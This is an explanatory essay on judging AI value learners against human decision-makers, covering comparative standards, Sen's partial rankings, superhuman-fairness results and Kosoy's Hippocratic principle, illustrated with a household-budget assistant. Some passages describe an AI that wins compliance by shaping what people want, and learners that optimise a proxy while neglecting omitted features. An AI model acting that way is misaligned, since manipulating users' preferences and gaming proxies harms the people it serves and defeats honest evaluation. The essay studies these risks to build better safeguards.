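# Judging value learners against human decision-makers

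## What is a value learner, and why compare it with people?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour, words or judgements, and acts on the result. The approach belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people would want. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so researchers hope a machine can learn it from evidence. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*, and describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood.

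Companies already sell AI agents that do something close to managing a family's spending. In Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager for my family*, a journalist describes handing a household with three children over to Meta's personal agent. *AI agents can save you money* (Bisaha, 2026) reported that such agents can cut a user's costs but give technology companies more private data. Suppose an assistant of this kind does the shopping, pays for the children's activities and books the holidays for two parents and three children. It works from old bank statements (behaviour), remarks such as "we eat out too much" (words) and the parents' ratings of past purchases (judgements), rather than a complete budget. From these it might assign a 70% probability to the hypothesis that the parents would give up restaurant meals to keep the eldest in violin lessons and 30% to the hypothesis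 that they would not, and spend accordingly.

### Closeness to the true values

Researchers usually judge such a system by how closely its estimate matches the family's true ranking of all the ways its money could go. This is an ideal standard, meaning that it measures how far a learner falls short of a perfect or true set of values.

The best-known worry about falling short comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. Test scores, for instance, track education well enough until schools start teaching only what is on the test.

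*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that makes this precise. In the model, true utility depends on many features of the world, a proxy for it depends on only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used on an omitted feature could have gone to one the proxy includes. For example, an assistant that counted only savings would end spending on violin lessons, holidays and decent coffee.

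Neth also gives a small numerical example with two goods, happiness and beauty, where true utility is their sum. The best achievable total is about 6.6, but an optimiser that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25. Whether that result is harmful depends on the starting point. It is a loss if the world began with 3 units of each good, a total of 6, but a slight improvement if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4. So even where a true utility function exists, a learner can fall far short of the ideal and still do better than the alternative.

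### If there is no true set to find

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. They also found that 53% treated values as static, but this figure is uncertain because the annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

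The alternative view is that values are partly constructed. The process of working them out settles some of their content, so no complete set exists beforehand. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects the psychological evidence. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their preferences also shift depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, they often like the chosen option more than they did before, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Some values don't depend on the process in this way. The parents want their children fed, however one phrases the question. But the family may well have had no answer about how to weigh violin lessons against restaurant meals until somebody raised the question.

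Closeness then fails as a test in two ways. Where the family had no settled answer, there is no true answer to compare with the assistant's estimate. And where the assistant's own questions and suggestions help to settle the answer, it can score well by moving the family towards its estimate. As Kanwal and Tran point out, testing whether preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

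In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda that accepts from the outset that a person's preferences have to be constructed. His reasons were partly philosophical and partly technical. The technical reason is that behaviour alone never determines preferences, even if the learner favours simple explanations. For example, a bank statement full of takeaway meals could belong to a family that loves takeaway or to one that hates it but is too tired to cook.

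Armstrong therefore starts with preferences in people's minds, which the agenda calls partial preferences. Each is a preference between two situations that differ in only one respect, as in "I would rather have a month's wages in the bank than nothing". Short hypothetical questions bring them out, but prolonged questioning can create preferences that were not there before. Each partial preference is weighted by its intensity. Preferences about preferences ("I want to be less stingy") then raise or lower those weights, and a weighted sum combines the partial preferences into one utility function for the person.

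Armstrong calls this synthesis, and he is explicit that designers build the resulting function rather than discover it. They have a good deal of freedom. One reasonable way of setting the weights might favour the violin and another the pension, and neither would misread the family. Armstrong hopes that all the reasonable ways lead to adequate outcomes.

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, Charlie Steiner applies the same idea to Goodhart's law. Steiner calls the familiar picture, in which a proxy drifts away from a person's true values, Absolute Goodhart. On that picture, value learning looks doomed because the target is almost impossibly small and every miss is bad. Steiner replaces it with Relative Goodhart, which has no true values in it. In the closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner writes that "we can only compare inferred values to other inferred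 values."

In the household, an engineer could build roughly three models of the family's priorities, one each from its bank statements, its conversation and its ratings. All three agree on the weekly shop. But if the assistant pursues the bank-statement model hard enough, it will start making purchases that score terribly on the other two. This gap between the models' scores is a relative form of Goodhart's law, and the engineer can compute it, unlike a model's distance from the truth.

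A computable test can still be insufficient, though. Three models fitted to one prosperous year could agree with one another and all be useless in a recession. There is also a regress, which Petersen (2020) describes in general terms in *Machines learning values*: judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require some further standard. Steiner would use people's own preferences about how they want to be modelled as that standard, and *Goodhart: Endgame* concedes that this is self-referential. A check from outside the models would help.

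### The comparative standard

One can compare the assistant with the parents, who have spent money for years without a utility function, sometimes well and sometimes badly. Saarinen (2024), in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, argues that people act acceptably without a fixed set of values. For example, people can tell that it is usually fine to leave a party early, but not if it is their sister's bachelorette party. Saarinen would grade a learner on how desirable its behaviour is and how open it stays to revising its values. Both are matters of degree, so one can put the assistant and the parents on the same scale.

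A comparative standard tests whether a learner does at least as well as a stated alternative. It does not require the learner to copy that alternative, which matters because Steiner regards copying as a failure. In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner argues that people who agree on every everyday case can disagree widely on novel ones, and that mimicking them is not enough for the situations the future may bring.

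A comparative standard has four parts, and a claim that omits any of them has no definite meaning. The comparator is the alternative to the learner, here the parents deciding as they usually do. The yardstick is the measure used to score both, such as the number of purchases per hundred that either parent regrets a month later. The margin is how much worse than the comparator the learner may be and still pass, or how much better it must be. The range is the set of decisions covered, such as routine shopping over three months. If *r*(L) is the learner's regret rate over that range, *r*(C) the comparator's and *m* the margin, the learner passes when *r*(L) ≤ *r*(C) + *m*. A negative *m* means the learner must do better than the comparator.

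The table below uses invented figures. The assistant passes the version in the top row and fails each of the others, which differ from it in one part.

| Part changed | Standard | Comparator's score | Assistant's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Parents as usual; regrets per 100 routine purchases; up to 2 more allowed | 12 | 10 | Pass |
| Comparator | The parent who is better with money, deciding alone | 7 | 10 | Fail |
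| Yardstick | Monthly savings; a shortfall of up to $50 allowed | $300 | $220 | Fail |
| Margin | At least 3 fewer regrets per 100 required | 12 | 10 | Fail |
| Range | Large one-off purchases only | 1 in 10 | 4 in 10 | Fail |

The yardstick row also needs a new margin, because the margin is measured in the yardstick's units. The range row can be misleading. If we pool the hundred small purchases with the ten large ones, the parents regret 13 out of 110 and the assistant's choices lead to 14 regrets, a difference of less than one per hundred. The assistant passes again, even though it is four times as likely as the parents to buy the wrong car.

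Medical researchers fix these parts before they collect data. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, the comparator was standard double reading of each scan, the range was women in the national screening programme, and the yardsticks included cancers detected, women recalled and false alarms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (P = .052). The investigators reported this as evidence that detection had not declined. If they had required proof of improvement at that stage, the result would not have met that standard. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method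 is at most a set amount worse than the old one. It also cites later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without.

The scan-reading software is not a value learner. Its evaluators can check its readings against biopsies, because whether a tumour is present doesn't depend on who reads the scan. The family has no comparable test for whether the violin was worth it.

### Three things to compare with

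Asking whether a value learner does as well as a person requires specifying which person. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticises claims of "human-level" AI because they depend on the benchmark and on the people researchers happened to sample. For tests of ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing the machine with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same conditions. That comparison is sensible for reasoning puzzles but suits the household badly, because a representative adult knows nothing about this family.

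For value learners the main candidates are unaided choice, an existing institution and the status quo trajectory.

Unaided choice is what the parents would decide without the assistant's help or influence. It is the comparator closest to the people whose values are at issue, and the one used in the Hippocratic principle, a proposed guarantee that a learner does no worse than the person it serves. It leaves out people who live with the decision but do not make it, such as the children or a grandmother who depends on a monthly transfer. It also leaves out other help, such as a spreadsheet or a blunt friend. Unaided choice also becomes harder to find the longer the parents use the assistant, because after two years its suggestions will have influenced even the decisions they make on their own.

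An institution involves more people but lacks close knowledge of the household. For a family in trouble, it might be a debt-counselling service or the court that divides the money when the parents separate. People tolerate institutions largely because they offer a hearing, stated reasons and a right of appeal, which a comparison of decisions alone ignores.

The status quo trajectory is the course events would take if nobody used the learner, including changes in what people value. Over five years the children grow up, the parents perhaps lose their taste for restaurants, and debts may grow. Comparing the learner with this trajectory captures slow effects that a purchase-by-purchase comparison misses, but it ignores whether the trajectory is any good. If a family is heading for bankruptcy, its trajectory is easy to improve on. The standard can also be very hard to meet. Kanwal and Tran describe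 a rule from Carroll and colleagues that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every version of the person's preferences, and they expect that in practice it would often recommend doing nothing.

Whichever comparator one picks, three questions remain. The first is whether anyone can measure the comparison. Regret is easy to count, but the parents may disagree about what to regret, and the assistant may influence what they regret. The second is whether the standard is too permissive. Many families handle money badly, so matching them is a small achievement for a system that could do much better. The third is how to treat errors of a kind that people do not make. Parents in different homes make different mistakes at different times, such as buying a bad sofa or forgetting a bill. One assistant serving a million homes could cancel the same insurance policy in all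 of them in the same week, and its average regret rate might still be 10 in 100.

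## Can a learner be called better without an agreed measure of better?

Economists were arguing about how to judge imperfect alternatives long before anybody built a value learner. In *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969), Harold Demsetz attacked colleagues who compared existing institutions with an ideal and called them inefficient wherever they fell short. He named this habit the nirvana approach and recommended comparing real arrangements with one another, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, his immediate target was Kenneth Arrow, who had shown how a free market might produce too little innovation and then assumed that government intervention would bring the economy closer to the optimum. Demsetz granted that ideal intervention might help, but Arrow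 had not shown that actual intervention would.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies, and all three apply to the household assistant. The "grass is greener" fallacy assumes that because one arrangement is flawed, the other must be better. People can commit it by seeing the assistant buy the wrong car and handing everything back to the parents, or by counting the parents' regrets and handing everything to the assistant. The "free lunch" fallacy treats something unavoidable as waste, such as the time the assistant spends on questions that anyone would have to ask to learn the family's priorities. The "people could be different" fallacy blames an arrangement for failing with people as they are. An assistant will not work if it depends on tired parents carefully rating every purchase.

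Demsetz did not always follow this advice. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz's well-known paper on property rights, published two years before the attack, claimed to compare several institutions but analysed only one. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where an evaluator may have years of records of human decisions but only a demonstration of the machine's.

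Demsetz also accepted measuring how far each real option diverges from an ideal norm and picking the closest one. This works in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, where the true total is known. If values are partly constructed, there may be no such norm, so the comparative standard needs a stronger argument than Demsetz's.

### Ranking two options without knowing the best

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that a description of a perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which of two imperfect societies is more just. Political philosophers, above all John Rawls, had concentrated on producing such a description. Sen points out that knowing the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world doesn't help somebody choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. His 2008 lecture of the same title compares the United States with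 more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance to the same country with that one problem solved. Neither is perfectly just, but one can rank them without settling what a perfectly just country would be like.

Sen argues that an ideal is not enough to rank options by how close they come to it, because they differ from it in several dimensions at once and the ideal does not determine how to weigh them. An option that resembles the ideal more closely can also be less valuable. A person who likes red wine best and white wine second may dislike a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red than white is. Similarly, if the parents' ideal is violin lessons with a good teacher, and they can't afford one, lessons with a bad teacher may be worse than no lessons.

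### When an improvement leads the wrong way

The philosopher A. John Simmons, who defended Rawls's approach in 2010, objected that a sequence of improvements can end in the wrong place. In a mountain range where height stands for justice, a walker who always steps uphill may finish on a minor summit, with a deep valley between it and the highest peak. Simmons argued that the walker needs to know where the highest peak is to avoid this. Gerald Gaus, another political philosopher, used the same landscape to show that making things better now and heading for the ideal can require different choices.

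Two changes may each be good alone but bad together, or making one first may rule out the other. Suppose a family's finances rate 5 out of 10. Handing them to an assistant raises the rating to 6 within a month. Learning to budget together would lower it to 4 for half a year while the parents argued, then raise it to 8. But after two years with the assistant, neither parent knows what anything costs, and the family can no longer reach 8. The assistant is the better choice when judged over a month but the worse one over three years.

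The objection is sound as a warning about short-range comparisons, but it is weaker against the claim that one can compare options without an ideal. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, notes that Sen proposes both to do without a theory of the ideal and to stop pursuing an ideal in action. The mountain range example counts only against the second proposal. It is still true that 6 is better than 5, and the mistake is to take every step that passes such a test. We can correct this by comparing three years with the assistant to three years of learning to budget, which are both real possibilities, so nobody has to describe the perfect household.

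The peak is also hard to find. Gaus doubted that people know enough about distant social arrangements to use them as guides, and Carroll argues in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* that working out both the target and the route to it is much harder than defenders of ideal targets suggest. When values are constructed, three years of budgeting may also change what the parents want, and therefore how good each option is for them. A sensible evaluator would therefore look further ahead and include the ability to reverse a decision among the measures. That still requires a forecast, and three-year forecasts about families are not very good.

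### Keeping only what every yardstick agrees on

The harder problem is that the rating out of 10 has no stated basis. A comparison needs a measure of what counts as better, and people who disagree about the ideal will usually disagree about the measure too.

Sen illustrates the disagreement with three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. A utilitarian would probably lean towards Anne, an egalitarian towards Bob and a libertarian towards Carla. None of them is being selfish or careless, and Sen sees no way to choose one of the three arguments over the others without being arbitrary.

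In other cases the disagreement makes no difference. Sen lists four separate reasons to think the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a mistake: it lacked international agreement, it rested on poor information, the government misled its public, and the consequences were bad. A person who accepts all four doesn't need to decide which matters most, since each supports the same conclusion.

The general rule gives a partial ranking, in which option *x* ranks above option *y* if *x* scores at least as high on every reasonable yardstick and higher on at least one. If the yardsticks disagree, the two options stay unranked, which is different from being tied. Any small improvement to one of two tied options would put it ahead, but unranked options can remain unranked after such an improvement. Slightly strengthening Anne's claim to the flute, for example, would not defeat Bob's. Sen expects some gaps in the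 ranking to be permanent, either because information is missing or because the considerations conflict, but he still regards such a ranking as useful.

The partial ranking leaves many of the questions people most want answered unresolved. Suppose the assistant leaves the family with fewer regrets and more savings than the parents would, but the children spend fewer hours on activities they enjoy. The partial ranking then places neither the assistant nor the parents above the other. It also depends heavily on which yardsticks count as "reasonable". Sen requires a yardstick to survive critical scrutiny in public discussion, which is a process and does not produce a list. The rule for changing preferences that Kanwal and Tran describe has the same structure as the partial ranking, since every version of a person's values must approve the change.

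### Guarantees when nobody knows the weights

Machine-learning researchers reached a similar idea while trying to get machines to learn a task from human demonstrations without anyone writing down exactly what made a demonstration good.

Suppose three human panels decide applications for debt relief. One can score each panel by its error, the share of cases it gets wrong, and by its disparity, the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants. Panel A has an error of 20% and a disparity of 10%. Panel B has 15% and 20%, and panel C has 30% and 5%. Everyone agrees that both numbers should be low, but nobody agrees on how much each matters. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂, the total cost of a panel's decisions is

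cost = *w*₁ × error + *w*₂ × disparity.

In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed feature matching, a method that works without knowing the weights. A feature is any measured quantity that enters the cost, here error and disparity. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and Abbeel and Ng look for one whose expected features equal the demonstrators' averages. The three panels average 21.7% error and 11.7% disparity. A learner with exactly those figures has the panels' average cost whatever the weights are, because the cost is a weighted sum of the features.

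This guarantee requires very little information, but it ensures only mediocre performance, because the learner has to be wrong as often as the panels are.

In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire improved on this by also assuming that no weight is negative, which settles which direction is worse on each measure. They treated the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the average demonstrator. If the weights must add up to one, the opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the measure where the learner's lead is smallest. The learner therefore maximises its smallest lead. It can always keep that lead at zero or above by behaving like the average demonstrator, and if the smallest lead is positive, the learner does better under every permitted weighting.

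A learner with an error of 14% and a disparity of 9% is 7.7 points ahead of the panels' average on error and 2.7 points ahead on disparity. Its guaranteed lead is the smaller of the two, 2.7 points.

A learner dominates a panel of human decision-makers if it is at least as good on every measure considered and better on at least one. No set of non-negative weights on those measures can then favour the panel. But if the learner is worse on even one measure, giving weight only to that measure favours the panel. Dominance is therefore the same as Sen's partial ranking when each possible set of non-negative weights is treated as a separate criterion.

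Beating an average can be a weak achievement, however. A learner with 21% error and 11% disparity beats the panels' average on both measures, but it dominates none of them, because panels A and B make fewer errors and panel C has less disparity.

Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, therefore count individual decision-makers. Write *f*ₖ(L) for the learner's score on measure *k* and *f*ₖ(H) for the score of a randomly drawn human decision-maker, with lower scores better. The learner is γ-superhuman ("gamma-superhuman") if

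P( *f*ₖ(L) ≤ *f*ₖ(H) for every *k* ) ≥ γ.

A learner dominates a human decision-maker if it does at least as well on every measure, and it is γ-superhuman if it dominates a share γ of them. The learner at (14%, 9%) dominates panels A and B but not C, so it is 67%-superhuman against these three. No panel dominates another, so each panel scores zero when judged against the other two. Memarrast and colleagues also show that when dominance has to be strict, at most a share 1 − γ of the human decision-makers can be γ-superhuman, so at most one in ten could be 90%-superhuman.

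Panel C remains unranked against the learner, but partial agreement on the weights would settle the comparison. The learner makes 16 points fewer errors than panel C and has 4 points more disparity, so it is better overall unless a point of disparity matters at least four times as much as a point of error. People who disagree about the exact weights might still all agree that disparity matters less than that, in which case the learner ranks above all three panels.

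### Turning a count into something a machine can learn from

The share γ is awkward to train on. It counts panels, so it stays flat while the learner improves and then jumps when the learner overtakes another panel. A training algorithm needs to know whether a small change helped. Ziebart and colleagues had introduced a smoother quantity in 2022, called subdominance, which Memarrast and colleagues apply to fairness:

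subdominance(L, H) = Σₖ max{ 0, αₖ × (*f*ₖ(L) − *f*ₖ(H)) + 1 }.

The positive number αₖ sets a margin of 1/αₖ. On each measure, the penalty is zero if the learner beats the human by at least that margin, and it grows steadily the further the learner falls short of it. The table below uses a margin of 2 percentage points on both measures, so each α is 0.5.

| Panel | Error | Disparity | Does the learner at (14%, 9%) dominate it? | Subdominance |
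|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 15% | 20% | Yes | 0.5 |
| C | 30% | 5% | No | 3.0 |

The learner dominates panel A but beats it by only 1 point on disparity, half the margin, so it gets a penalty of 0.5. Against panel C it is 4 points worse on disparity, so the penalty is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. The average is 1.33. Whenever the learner is worse than a panel on some measure, that measure alone contributes more than 1, so average subdominance is never smaller than the share of panels the learner fails to match. Lowering the average therefore limits how many panels it can fail to match.

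Another result covers decision-makers whose decisions were not used in training. Suppose *N* sets of human decisions are independent draws from one population, and *s* of them still fall within the learner's margin on at least one measure after training. The learner is then on average at least (1 − *s*/*N*)-superhuman for that population. If 5 of 50 sets fall within the margin, this lower bound is 90%.

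Memarrast and colleagues present the approach as a way to avoid specifying a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The definition of γ-superhuman does avoid this, but the training does so less fully. The algorithm learns the values of α from the data, and those values influence what it sacrifices when it can't beat everyone on every measure. In one experiment, α was 62.62 for prediction error and 4.98 for one of the fairness measures. Inside the margin, training therefore penalized losing a point of accuracy over twelve times as much as losing a point on that fairness measure, although nobody had argued for that ratio.

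### Results against synthetic and human demonstrators

The 2023 experiments used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on two standard datasets. The Adult dataset has 45,222 records and was used to predict whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year, with groups defined by gender. COMPAS has 6,172 records of criminal defendants and was used to predict reoffending, with groups defined by race.

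Memarrast and colleagues scored decisions on prediction error and three kinds of unfairness. Demographic parity compares the groups' rates of positive decisions. Equalized odds compares those rates separately for people whose correct label is positive and those whose correct label is negative. Predictive rate parity compares how often a given decision turns out to be right in each group. Earlier researchers had proved that several common fairness conditions cannot in general all hold at once, so a method that avoids choosing between them was attractive.

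The decision-makers were synthetic. Existing fairness algorithms, trained on random portions of the data, produced 50 sets of decisions for each experiment. To imitate human error, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels and group memberships that these algorithms learned from. The table gives, for each of several methods, the share of the 50 sets that it beat on all four measures.

| Method | Adult, no noise | Adult, noise 0.2 | COMPAS, no noise | COMPAS, noise 0.2 |
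|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance training | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Optimising three fairness measures together | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Correcting for demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Correcting for equalized odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |

(The 96% is probably a little high. The same learner beat only 94% of the sets on demographic parity alone, and it can't have beaten more than that on everything.)

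Subdominance training was the only method that did well in every column. But two older methods also scored 100% on COMPAS without noise, so that test was not very demanding. A high share also didn't guarantee the best accuracy. On the noise-free Adult data, subdominance training had an error of 21.1%, against 19.6% for the method that optimised three fairness measures together.

The row for demographic parity correction shows that a learner's share can rise while its own scores get worse. On the Adult data, its share rose from 16% to 86% when the researchers added noise, even though it scored worse on all four measures, because the decision-makers it was compared with had deteriorated even more. Memarrast and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the human decisions are well-intentioned attempts at a sensible trade-off. If they aren't, a learner could beat them on every measure and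 still be unfair.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that people try to find the best trade-off. It builds on Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing hard decisions look for an acceptable option and stop when they find one. What counts as acceptable can change with experience or tiredness. For example, a parent who compares five energy tariffs in January may take the first one offered in December.

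A learner dominates a demonstration if it does at least as well on every feature the demonstrator cares about. If the demonstration was acceptable to that person, the learner's behaviour is acceptable too, wherever the person's threshold was that day. The only assumption is that making any of the listed features worse never makes the behaviour better overall by the person's standards.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with 100 deliberately imperfect demonstrations for each. They measured how often a learner dominated a demonstration, which guarantees that the learner is acceptable, and divided this by how often one demonstration dominated another. A learner that matches the typical demonstrator therefore scores 1. Their main method, which trained in the simulator, scored between 1.03 and 2.64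 across the five tasks. The rival methods had erratic results. One of them, T-REX, kept the pole upright almost perfectly but scored 0.04, because it moved the cart sideways much more than any demonstrator had. It had optimised the pole's balance and neglected the cart's movement, as in the proxy problem that Neth describes.

These simulators also have a true score, which the learners never saw, and guaranteed acceptability often did not go with success on that score.

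| Task | Method | Acceptability (1 = typical demonstrator) | True score | Demonstrators' mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Focused satisficing, main version | 1.03 | 268 | 113 |
| Lunar lander | Focused satisficing, with learned features | 2.24 | −269 | 113 |
| Hopping robot | GAIL, which imitates behaviour | 6.40 | 601 | 858 |
| Hopping robot | T-REX, given the same features | 0.00 | 2,657 | 858 |
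| Walking robot | Behavioural cloning | 8.73 | 526 | 891 |

A learner that dominated demonstrations more than six times as often as other learners was worse at hopping, probably because the listed costs leave out something the true score includes. For example, the researchers add up costs over a whole run, so a robot that falls over early may accumulate very little cost. It would then dominate a robot that keeps going, because its total would be lower on every listed cost.

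In the most relevant test, non-expert players landed the simulated spacecraft with a game controller and averaged 173 points. The main version of focused satisficing averaged 193, the other four versions scored between −487 and 6, and the rival methods scored between −569 and −75. Only the main version beat the average human player, and it did so in a game, with costs supplied by the researchers.

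### Who picks the measures?

Every result so far takes the list of measures as given, and whoever writes that list has a lot of influence over the outcome. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their learner does not account for any kind of fairness that is not among its measures. Suppose panel A also gives applicants written reasons in 90% of cases and the learner never does. If that measure is added, the learner no longer dominates panel A. Leaving it out hides a loss that applicants might care about a great deal.

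A longer list of measures ignores fewer concerns, but it rarely produces a verdict, because one decision-maker is less likely to dominate another by coming out ahead on every measure. If two decision-makers are equally likely to come out ahead on each measure, and the measures are independent, the chance that one dominates the other is one half with two measures, one in eight with four, and about one in 500 with ten. Real measures overlap, so the chance falls more slowly, but it still falls. Somebody therefore has to decide which concerns matter enough to list, and disagreement about that is a disagreement about values, although a smaller one than a disagreement about exact weights.

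The guarantees also require everyone to know whether a higher or lower number is better. This is easy for error rates but not for much of family life. Parents who say "we eat out too much" may also regard Friday dinner as the best part of their week, so a lower restaurant bill isn't clearly an improvement. Saving more is good up to a point and then becomes stinginess. One could instead measure the distance from a target level of saving, but the family would then have to agree on the target.

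If the direction of each measure is unknown, a learner that has to do at least as well as the parents under every weighting, positive or negative, must match them exactly on each measure, since any difference would count against it under some weighting. This is feature matching again. A learner can optimise if the weights are known, and can try to dominate the parents if only the directions are known, but without either the only safe course is to imitate them. If the family hasn't settled whether eating out is good or bad, for example, eating out less doesn't count as an improvement on what the parents did.

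Finally, three of the four measures in the 2023 experiments (prediction error, equalized odds and predictive rate parity) require labels that record the right answer. A household's income is a matter of fact, so the Adult dataset can supply it. Reoffending is harder to label, because records show only what came to official attention, and in studies of bail nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. There may be no right answer to record for the choice between violin lessons and restaurant meals. The fourth measure, demographic parity, needs no labels because it is calculated without regard to whether the decisions were correct. An evaluator could apply something like it to the family by checking how evenly the assistant divides the activities budget among the three children, but this would not show whether the money was well spent.

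## Can a learner be guaranteed to do no worse than the person it serves?

Dominance over a sample of people depends on a list of measures that somebody else has drawn up. In March 2021 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a guarantee that relies on the judgement of the one person the AI serves. Her Hippocratic principle requires an AI not to make the situation worse, in expectation, than if the user had acted alone. The expectation is based on the user's own beliefs, and "worse" is defined by the user's own view of how good the situation is.

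### The Hippocratic principle as an inequality

Kosoy imagines a user and an AI sharing one set of controls, such as a keyboard. At each step the AI either acts or hands control to the user. Her condition is that, for every *T*,

E(υ∼ζ) [ ( E(πᵘ, μ)[*V*(*T*)] − E(πᵃ, μ)[*V*(*T*)] )₊ ] ≤ ε.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| υ | A "universe": one complete hypothesis about the world and the user |
| ζ | The AI's prior, meaning the probability it gives to each universe |
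| πᵘ | The user's policy when acting alone, which depends on υ |
| πᵃ | The AI's policy, including when it hands over control |
| μ | How the environment responds to actions, which depends on υ |
| *T* | The event that fixes when somebody measures the outcome |
| *V*(*T*) | How good the situation is at that point from the user's point of view, which depends on υ |
| (*x*)₊ | *x* if *x* is positive, and zero otherwise |
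| ε | A small margin |

The symbol (*x*)₊ stops a gain in one universe from making up for a loss in another. Suppose the household assistant is considering whether to cancel restaurant meals, and thinks it 70% likely that the parents would give them up for violin lessons. On a scale of 0 to 100, the parents would rate their situation 60 if left alone, 75 if the assistant cancels the meals and its guess is right, and 40 if it cancels them and its guess is wrong. The expected rating from cancelling is 64.5, which is above 60, so an assistant that maximised expected value would go ahead. The Hippocratic calculation leaves out the gain of 15 and counts only the shortfall of 20, which has a 30% chance of occurring and so contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6. Unless ε is at least 6, the assistant has to do something else, such as ask.

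The AI assigns the probabilities, so the user gets little protection in a universe the AI considers unlikely. If it assigns the true universe probability *p*, the shortfall there can be as large as ε/*p*. With ε = 1 and *p* = 0.01, that is 100 points, the full range of the parents' scale.

Kosoy uses the principle to argue that anyone who already has a Hippocratic AI should run it rather than keep looking for a better design. The user could do that looking alone, so the comparison already covers it, and running the AI is at least as good from the user's point of view, to within ε. The comparator is more demanding than it first appears, because it includes any better assistant the parents would have found next year. The argument depends on the parents' beliefs about what they would find, and those could be wrong.

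Because the condition must hold for every *T*, the assistant also can't put the family through a bad year to get a good one later, unless the parents would also expect the good year to follow. A reader of the proposal worried that this rules out much of what makes a superhuman system useful, since chess programs beat people partly with moves that look bad to people. Kosoy replied that a user can value a move without understanding it, for instance if they know it came from an exhaustive search. She also accepted that a Hippocratic chess program would probably play worse than an unconstrained one.

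An AI that always hands control to the user satisfies the inequality but is useless. The difficulty is improving on the user's decisions without adding much risk.

### Picking from the best of what a person might do

Kosoy's method uses quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor had introduced several years earlier. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by some proxy for what the person wants. It then picks at random from the best fraction *q*, favouring the actions the person would take more often. At *q* = 1 it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it comes to pick the highest-scoring action the person might take.

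The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of *q*, so scaling their probabilities to sum to 1 multiplies each by 1/*q*. If the person takes action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Suppose the assistant books holidays and ranks them by price. The parents would book through a fraudulent site with impossibly low prices once in 1,000 bookings. An assistant that always took the cheapest option would choose that site whenever it appeared. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose it at most once in 100 bookings.

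That is still ten times the parents' own rate, so the assistant does no worse overall only if it gains enough elsewhere. If the fraud costs $3,000, the parents lose an average of $3 per booking to it and the quantilizer loses up to $30, so to be sure of doing no worse, the quantilizer has to save at least $27 more per booking than the parents do. At *q* = 0.5 it loses at most $6 and needs to save only $3 more, but picking from the better half of the parents' bookings saves less than picking from the best tenth.

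The bound weakens quickly when a disaster takes several steps. If the quantilizer samples each of *n* choices separately, a particular sequence can become (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely. Suppose emptying the pension fund takes six choices, and the parents would make all six one time in a million. At *q* = 0.1 the multiplier is also a million, so the bound on the probability is 1 and gives no protection. The assistant could instead rank and sample whole six-step plans, which keeps the multiplier at 10. However, a plan from the best tenth of the parents' plans may be only slightly better than usual at each step.

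### Steering an hour at a time

Kosoy's example protocol, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, applies quantilizing to short periods. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, explains how it works:

1. The user works on a hard task and regularly reports a timeline, giving the chances of having succeeded or failed within an hour, a day, a month and so on without further help.
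2. At first the AI mostly hands over control. It learns what the user tends to do, and which actions lead to more hopeful reports.
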